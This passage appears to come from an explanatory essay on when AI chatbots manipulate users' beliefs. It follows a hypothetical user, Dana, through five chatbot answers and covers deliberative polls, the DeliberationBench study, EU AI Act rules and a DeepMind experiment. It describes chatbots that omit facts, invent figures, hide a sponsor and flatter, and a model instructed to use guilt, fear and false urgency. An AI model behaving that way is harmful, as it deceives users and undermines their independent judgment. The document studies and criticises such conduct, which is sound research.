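An AI could steer someone's reflection just by asking questions. Suppose the chatbot in version (b), which never mentions the injured cyclists, then asks Dana what a serious crash does to a family, how sure she is that drivers would slow down without a roundabout, and what an impatient motorist might say against it. She thinks carefully about each question. All of them are fair, but none leads her to think about cyclists. If the test required only that people reflect, the chatbot could make its influence legitimate by guiding her reflection itself. So Dana needs an outside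 discussion partner even when the influencer only asks questions.

### Opportunity, encouragement or actual reflection

A test that requires only an opportunity to reflect on and discuss information is easy for honest influencers to meet and leaves people free to focus on other things. Its weakness is that an influencer can rely on people not using the opportunity. A company that knows almost nobody opens the sources its chatbot links to gives up very little by linking to them, even when they contradict the chatbot.

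Requiring actual reflection would close that loophole, but it would also hold honest writers responsible for readers who skim. It wouldn't protect people either, because those who weighed an AI's suggestions as they wrote were reflecting, and so were those who became more extreme while thinking alone.

Encouragement falls between these. General encouragement takes little effort, but it can mislead, as the invitation in version (c) may do, and a warning about bias can make people resist the truth. Encouragement is more useful when it includes what to look for. For example, a chatbot could tell Dana to find out what happened to cyclists at similar junctions. But a chatbot that can tell her this could usually give her the figure, and the improvement then comes more from better information than from reflection.

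The most defensible version of the test therefore requires influencers to give people a chance to reflect in every ordinary case, and to add specific encouragement when they have good reason to expect that people will otherwise miss something important. It never requires people to reflect. The test would require nothing more of the chatbot in version (a), which has already told Dana about both the crashes and the cyclists. A council engineer who leaves out the cyclists would have to do more than remind her that she can look things up at the library.

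## Comparing chatbots' influence with organised public deliberation

Whether a roundabout reduces crashes is a factual question, so researchers could check whether a chatbot moved Dana closer to the truth. They can't do this for an opinion, such as whether the government should tax wealth, but they can compare the chatbot's influence with how opinions change when people have unusually good conditions to reflect and talk. James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to create those conditions.

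### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a page by his research group at Stanford University, there have been over 150 such polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population about a set of policy proposals.
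2. They invite these people to a weekend of discussion and send those who accept a briefing document with the main arguments on each side. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. Trained moderators keep the talk civil and make sure that every major argument comes up.
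4. The groups write questions, and panels of experts and policymakers with opposing views answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

The groups don't have to agree on a policy, which reduces the pressure to conform. In many polls, researchers also question a control group that doesn't deliberate, so they can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the week's news.

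A deliberative poll provides everything a real opportunity to reflect requires: time, other sources, people to talk to and freedom to disagree. Fishkin and Luskin also say that factual claims should be reasonably accurate, opponents should answer each argument, and every view with significant public support should get attention. The reflection test has no such conditions, so a deliberative poll is a stricter standard.

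### Why its designers trust the results

The lab claims that the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. Fishkin and Luskin cite several findings to support this. Participants learn a lot. In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, for example, the share who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16 to 73 per cent. Those who know most at the end usually account for a disproportionate share of the overall change in opinion, and social background hardly predicts who changes their mind or in which direction.

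In a Danish poll held before the 2000 referendum on the euro, researchers also tested participants' knowledge when they arrived for the weekend event. Participants had talked to family and colleagues in the preceding weeks, and each side had mostly learned facts that supported its own position. During the weekend, each side learned the facts it had been avoiding. This is only one poll, but it suggests that people who use an ordinary opportunity to reflect and discuss may still hear mainly one side.

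*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. The poll covered 47 proposals, 26 of which strongly divided Democrats from Republicans. The two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of those 26, while the views of a control group of 844 people hardly changed. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

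Support for one proposal, a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child, fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 per cent among Republicans. Democrats had raised concerns about the cost of several ambitious proposals, given the national debt.

Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to contribute to the change. When Fishkin and Luskin wrote in 2005, researchers knew little about how much the moderators, the briefing document, the mix of people in each group and other parts of the event each contributed.

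### How DeliberationBench uses the polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence by how closely the opinion changes it produces resemble those in deliberative polls. The idea is attractive partly because people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change minds about it.

They took 65 proposals in 12 topics from four American polls, which had 2,460 participants between them.

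| Deliberative poll | Participants | Topics used |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes; government benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets; alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting; rules that make voting easier or harder |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | Six topics on how AI chatbots should behave |

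Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 other Americans online. They randomly assigned each person to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

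In many persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model which side to argue for. Here the models discussing policy received only one instruction, not to reveal their name or maker. Participants read instructions to use the chatbot as a discussion partner to explore their own views. They could send two to ten messages, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

The control group matters because more than half of the proposals concern chatbots themselves, such as whether a chatbot should seem as human as possible. Talking to any chatbot, even about holidays, could change someone's mind about that.

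### The average shifts matched

About 44 per cent of the people who discussed a topic said the chatbot had changed their views. To compare the chatbots with the polls, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average shift on each proposal in both settings. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after conversations with chatbots.

The p-value for this association was 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for the proposals about chatbots. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed. In the control group, the p-values were 0.46 and 0.26, so there was no evidence of an association. Among people who had discussed their topic, the association also held within groups that shared a party or a starting opinion.

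This is good evidence that the two kinds of influence are related, but a low p-value doesn't mean that the relationship is strong. The comparison with the control group is also weaker than it looks, because a modest association would have been harder to detect among the roughly 85 control participants per topic than among the roughly 255 who discussed it.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the discussions produced the shifts, not people's independent thinking about the issue. The control group doesn't quite establish this, because its members spent the time on travel. A better comparison would include people who spent ten minutes alone thinking about the topic. If their opinions shifted in the same way, reflection would explain more of the effect and the chatbot less.

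The six models influenced people in very similar ways. They differed on one topic, emission targets, with a p-value of 0.01, but 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Participants still had clear preferences among the models. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities.

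### The spread of opinion did not

Hewitt and colleagues also measured how far apart people's opinions were, using the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average). It fell by 0.13 points in the polls. After conversations with chatbots, it rose by 0.11 points for the political proposals and 0.10 for those about chatbots. This rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so the conversations may have pushed opinions further apart, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

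The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but grew by a negligible 0.03 with chatbots (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this second analysis before the experiment, so it deserves less weight.

A deliberative poll and a chatbot can shift average opinion equally but have different effects on the spread of opinion. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a group supports a policy at 8 out of 10 and the other half at 2, for an average of 5. After a deliberative poll, the supporters stay at 8 and the opponents rise to 4. After talking to a chatbot, the supporters rise to 9.5 and the opponents to 2.5. The average is 6 in both cases, but the gap between the halves shrinks from 6 points to 4 after the poll and grows to 7 after the chatbot conversation.

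### Is sycophancy the explanation?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have caused the difference. A chatbot that agrees with both supporters and opponents of a wealth tax could make each side more confident, whereas a stranger from the other party would probably challenge them. But Hewitt and colleagues stress that their analysis doesn't confirm this explanation. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable version of the same model and measuring whether opinions spread further apart with the more agreeable one.

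Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. If the chatbots had only agreed with people, it would be unclear why opponents of a proposal moved in the same direction as opponents in the polls. At most, sycophancy may have weakened an influence that otherwise resembled deliberation.

The chatbots may also have failed to bring people together because they aren't people. In America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans spent a weekend in groups of about 13, and their feelings towards the other party became much warmer. Nobody in the chatbot experiment met someone from the opposing side. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reflecting alone also made people more extreme, even without a chatbot to flatter them.

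Fishkin and Luskin report that the variance of opinion in their polls sometimes falls and sometimes rises. A rise isn't necessarily a bad sign, because deliberation can show people that they disagree more than they had realised.

### What a match reveals about reflection

The participants who used chatbots had ten minutes and no independent person to talk to, yet their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people who had a weekend of organised discussion. This suggests that people don't always need a full opportunity to reflect to move towards a considered opinion, but it doesn't show that the chatbot users changed their opinions by reflecting.

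Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because they want to judge the process that changes people's views, not the direction of the change. Their standard comes from a procedure, but the measurement compares only the resulting shifts. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. For example, a chatbot could lower support for the savings bonds by inventing an enormous cost, and its average shift would match the poll as well as that of a chatbot that gave the correct figure.

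For this reason, they want developers to use the benchmark alongside other tests, such as tests of whether a model increases people's belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly. They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls, because this would give a model a set conclusion to steer people towards in every conversation and reward whatever arguments got them there.

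The benchmark comes close to measuring manipulation as Fishkin defines it, because the poll estimates what people would accept under good conditions for thinking. But the estimate is for a population, so if a chatbot wrongly persuades one woman to support a policy and another to oppose it, the errors cancel out in the average.

A difference between a chatbot's influence and the poll results is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have done better than the poll. If hydrogen fuel has become much cheaper or more expensive since the 2021 poll, an up-to-date chatbot could rightly move people the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, and being especially suspicious of those that benefit the company that makes the model. Differences on some of the proposals could do so, including one that would let chatbots use people's past conversations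 without informing them. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a zero or, especially, a negative association with the poll results as the warning sign, and don't regard a perfect match as ideal.

### Are deliberative polls a good standard?

Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can decide what goes into the briefing document from a completely neutral position. This is a worry even though the best-informed participants drive the changes in opinion, because the people who studied the briefing most carefully might be the most misled if it left out something important. But there is some evidence against a consistent political slant. In 2019, opinion moved towards the Democrats' position on most of the polarised immigration proposals, while several of the Democrats' own economic proposals lost support.

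Other critics object to group discussion itself. Cass Sunstein has argued that groups that start on one side of an issue tend to become more extreme, as mock juries do. Fishkin and Luskin reply that only about half of their small groups became more extreme, and they credit the balanced materials and the confidential questionnaire for this. Lynn Sanders has argued that discussion favours privileged people. Their reply to her is weaker. Most participants said that the discussions were not dominated by a few people, but in 2005 Fishkin and Luskin had not yet tested whether other participants moved towards the views of educated white men.

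Opinions that change during deliberation may also change back. Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects of the America in One Room weekend faded, and according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views. Yet the Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes effects on how participants intended to vote more than a year later. If people abandon an opinion once they are home among friends, it is unclear whether the weekend had freed them from the influence of their usual surroundings or only exposed them to the influence of different ones.

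Much of the evidence for Deliberative Polling comes from its inventor, James Fishkin, and his collaborators. Fishkin holds the trademark, and a writer in Democracy Journal describes him as more or less owning and operating the practice. The findings may still be right, but independent replications would make the polls a stronger standard for comparison. Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that a different random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

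The standard is also limited in time and place. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. All the participants were American. The ideal of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, so people from other traditions may not accept it as neutral.

### A deliberative poll in Dana's town

Suppose Dana's town held a deliberative poll on the roundabout. Participants would hear that serious crashes fell and injuries to cyclists rose, and most would probably conclude that the roundabout was safer overall. Dana reaches the same conclusion in all five versions of her conversation. If the questionnaire covered only overall safety, a benchmark like DeliberationBench would rate all five chatbots the same.

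A question about cyclists' injuries would distinguish some of the versions. Poll participants would come to believe that these injuries had risen. Dana would believe this in version (a), would have no reason to in version (b), and would believe the opposite in version (c). The benchmark can therefore detect an omission or a falsehood, but only if the organisers think to ask about the relevant fact. No question about the junction would reveal the hidden sponsor in version (d) or the flattery in version (e), because Dana learns the same facts in those versions as in version (a).

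## What laws and AI developers require of systems that inform people

DeliberationBench is a research tool that developers can choose to use, but the European Union's AI Act is binding and bans some manipulative AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written their own rules or definitions.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act concerns "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act doesn't define any of these, but the European Commission explains them in guidelines from February 2025. According to the Commission, an AI system violates the article only if four conditions hold:

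1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses at least one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

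The ban on subliminal techniques follows the view that manipulation is hidden influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first proposal banned only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones. The Commission writes that the ban can now apply even when people know a system is trying to influence them, if they can't resist. Susser and colleagues would call such influence coercion.

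As the Commission reads the ban, deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. This is close to the trickery account, except that nobody has to intend the deception. A system might learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because the people who assess it give manipulative answers better ratings. A chatbot that just gets a fact wrong may fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health and elections. So the guidelines distinguish a random error from a learned tendency to mislead, and the verdict in Dana's version (c) depended on the same distinction.

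A chance to reflect matters most to the third condition. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people need to understand the relevant information, including their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Dana could think for a month and still not have the figure on cyclists. The Commission also cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A company therefore couldn't defend a misleading chatbot just by showing that its users had plenty of time to reflect. That chance to reflect might still count as evidence, because people who had time and independent sources are more likely to have been able to make an informed decision.

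A system can be lawful even if it leaves people no time to reflect. The Commission approves of systems that detect when drivers are drowsy and alert them to rest, much as Sunstein approves of the passenger who warns of a crash. A language-learning program may also use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees, even though she can't reflect on each one as it reaches her.

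Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also depends on distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not on an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. This resembles the suggestion that the reflection test should apply only to people who can reflect, with a different standard for those who can't.

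### The harm condition

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission advises authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would normally be too minor to count as significant. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would clearly meet the threshold.

This condition leaves a good deal of manipulation outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits are lasting. The method would still be objectionable under most accounts of manipulation, and it would fail the reflection test.

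The condition also means that the ban protects beliefs only weakly. The Commission mentions the formation of opinions and beliefs, but only as part of how a technique impairs decisions. Suppose Dana lives in the EU and votes for the roundabout after the chatbot falsely tells her that injuries to cyclists fell. A regulator would have to show that the falsehood changed her decision and that the decision was likely to cause significant harm. One vote seldom decides the result, and the roundabout would reduce serious crashes anyway, so the ban would almost certainly not apply, even if the chatbot had learned to lie.

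The Act's bans are narrow because violations carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly. Other laws cover milder cases. EU consumer law, for example, doesn't require significant harm. It protects an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This standard comes closer to the reflection test, because it assumes people use some of their opportunities to notice and check things. But in 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. Consumer law also applies only to decisions about buying and selling, so it doesn't cover Dana's case.

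### How far enforcement has gone

The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices indicate what those authorities may do, but they aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

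A separate rule that took effect on the same day requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rule protects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. Dana already knows she is using a chatbot, and she learns nothing about cyclists or construction firms from the label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, such labels also did not change how persuasive a message was. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that deceptive techniques may sometimes distort behaviour despite such notices.

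The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither was a case about manipulation under Article 5. But Help Net Security notes that providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks. Regulators may therefore be able to raise the subject without proving that a particular chatbot violated Article 5.

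The newest prohibition in Article 5 is easier to apply than the ban on manipulation. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can violate it by releasing a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. An authority can examine the images, the consent and the safeguards, but to prove manipulation it would have to reconstruct how a conversation affected someone's decision.

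### Sunstein's legal right

Sunstein has proposed a legal right against some forms of manipulation. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he worried that a general right would be too vague and too broad, and noted that the law doesn't forbid lying as such. He suggested starting by prohibiting particular practices, because he considers some manipulation a form of theft.

His example of the subscription that is hard to cancel fits this approach. In the interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he described laws that make it easy to cancel such services as a response to manipulation. He was less certain about algorithms that use knowledge of each person's vulnerabilities to sell them things, and said disclosure and social norms may work better than law in those cases.

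A chance to reflect and discuss would not satisfy a right of this kind. The subscriber has had months to think, and her friends may all agree that she should cancel, but she still needs an easy way to do it. A right modelled on theft would also do little for Dana, because a misleading answer about a junction takes none of her money. If the right were extended to cover beliefs, a court would have to decide which facts a speaker should have mentioned in a political argument, and many people would reasonably fear giving the state that power.

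### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Developers can set stricter standards for their own models than the law does, and they don't need fines to enforce them. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These rules follow the common view that manipulators bypass reason, so they face Gorin's objection that people can manipulate others with good arguments.

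Anthropic adds a second check: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This covers some of Gorin's cases, including the man who gives a woman two months of sound advice to prepare her for an enormous lie, who would fail the check. The check is similar to Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test and has the same weakness, that it depends on what the influencer is comfortable with.

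Besides avoiding manipulation, the constitution says Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions without presenting false balance, to support people's independent thinking, and to avoid flattery. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a quick answer about a bus timetable doesn't need to learn how to find one. This test of reliance is hypothetical, like Fishkin's definition of manipulation.

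The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more directly with one-sided truth. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, which includes concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. On questions with several sides, a model should explain how much support each view has and give it attention accordingly. A model that left out the cyclists to win Dana over would break this rule even if everything it told her was true. The ban on steering may not cover version (d), because the agenda there belongs to a construction firm and not to the model, but hiding the firm's role would conflict with OpenAI's general demand for honesty.

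Both companies' rules are stricter than the reflection test in one respect, because neither excuses a misleading answer on the grounds that the user could have checked it elsewhere. They are less strict in another, because a model can follow them without ensuring that the user has time to reflect or someone else to ask. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and finding out how the models do behave requires experiments.

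### Google DeepMind's definition and experiment

Google DeepMind's definition comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour and so treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains that a manipulator can undermine someone's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny.

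On this definition, a chance to reflect is therefore necessary for rational persuasion, but it isn't enough. The researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's judgment. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves her worse off. Whether Article 5 applies depends on outcomes. The researchers want developers to look at the process too, because developers can observe what a model does before releasing it.

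The researchers tested both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In one version, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

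Afterwards, participants answered again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

| Subject | Conversations compared with cards | Told to manipulate, compared with given only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to agree to a petition | No significant difference |
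| Investments | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more beliefs; otherwise no significant difference |
| Health supplements | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer | Reversed more preferences |

The researchers also had another AI model look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations on public policy. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. So a developer can't assume that a model will avoid these tactics just because nobody asked for them.

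Using more of these tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, it used them over three times as often in one version as in the other, but the results did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others was associated with more. These correlations don't show what effect the tactics had, since the model may have used appeals to fear or guilt when people were already resisting.

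The experiment is less informative about manipulation as a whole. Both versions of the model hid their goal, so neither was a rational persuader by the researchers' own definition, and with no open version to compare, the experiment can't show how much the hiding contributed. The health results may be partly due to the cards, which were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

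The researchers did not allow participants to leave the browser window during the study because its organisations and products were invented. The findings therefore concern people who could question the model but could not consult anyone or anything else.

The list of eight tactics also has gaps. None of the tactics clearly appears in Dana's five conversations, so a developer who counted only these tactics could find no manipulation in any of them. That developer would miss the omission of the cyclists, the false figure, the hidden sponsor and the flattery, although DeepMind's broader definition could cover each of these.

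### What Dana's chatbot would have to do

The chatbot could give Dana a better answer in 48 words: "Probably, yes. Serious crashes fell at similar junctions after the change, but injuries to cyclists rose, so it may not be safer if you cycle. Both figures come from the report linked here. The council's road engineer and the local cycling club may know more about this junction." This answer includes the main evidence on both sides, a source and two people or groups to ask.

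In version (a), where the chatbot already reports both findings fairly, only the link and the suggestion of whom to ask are new. The link adds almost no length, but it helps only if the report is easy to read and supports the claim. Suggesting people is riskier than it looks. If every answer ends with advice to consult an expert, users will learn to skip it, and some will feel that the chatbot is avoiding their question. The chatbot also influences Dana by choosing whom she hears from. A cycling club would be a good suggestion and the construction firm's helpline a bad one, because the club's members have a reason to raise problems that the crash figures might not show.

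To repair version (b), the chatbot has to add the missing figure, which takes one clause and makes the answer more useful. Deciding what else to add is harder. The chatbot could also tell Dana that some drivers dislike roundabouts, that the building work will be noisy and that one small study found no change in crashes. If each point got as much space as the fall in serious crashes, she might think the evidence was evenly divided. A sensible rule is to include contrary evidence when it would change what a careful person concludes or for whom the conclusion holds, and to say how strong that evidence is. The evidence about cyclists meets this standard, but the noise doesn't, because Dana asked about safety.

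Sometimes the chatbot won't have the figure, so it can't warn Dana about it. It can still tell her what its evidence covers, for example that the crash figures don't separate cyclists from everyone else. This takes one sentence and gives her something specific to look for.

Version (c) needs a correct figure, and the chatbot's invitation to ask for sources is a poor substitute. Before making the claim, the chatbot should find a source and check that it supports the claim. If it finds none, it should say that it doesn't know. Checking takes time, and a chatbot that refused to state anything without a source would be tiresome to use. The effort is easiest to justify for claims like this one, which people can't judge from experience and might act on. The chatbot should also attach the source to the claim, so that Dana can find an error without first suspecting one.

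In version (d), the chatbot should name the construction firm in a sentence before it gives the answer, so Dana can read the answer with the firm's interest in mind. Yet in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored books. Disclosure would let Dana ask why the cyclists came last, but it wouldn't correct their placement, so the chatbot would also have to order and word the findings as it would without a sponsor. The firm would then be paying for very little, so the main cost would be the developer's lost income.

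Removing the praise and urging from version (e) makes the answer shorter. Dana may enjoy the conversation less, which matters to a company that wants her to come back. When she hesitates, the chatbot should ask what worries her or give a reason she hasn't heard, rather than repeat that she should accept the conclusion. It may still tell her if she has misread a figure, since correcting a mistake isn't urging. A strict ban on urging would be harmful in other cases. For example, a chatbot should urge a user with chest pain to call an ambulance if they hesitate.

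Even with all these changes, a chatbot can't give people the time they need to reflect on and discuss information. It can only avoid taking time away, for example by not inventing a deadline. If Dana asks her question in the queue at the polling station, with two minutes left, she will have little use for a link or the name of a cycling club, so the chatbot should give her only the two findings and their relative weight.
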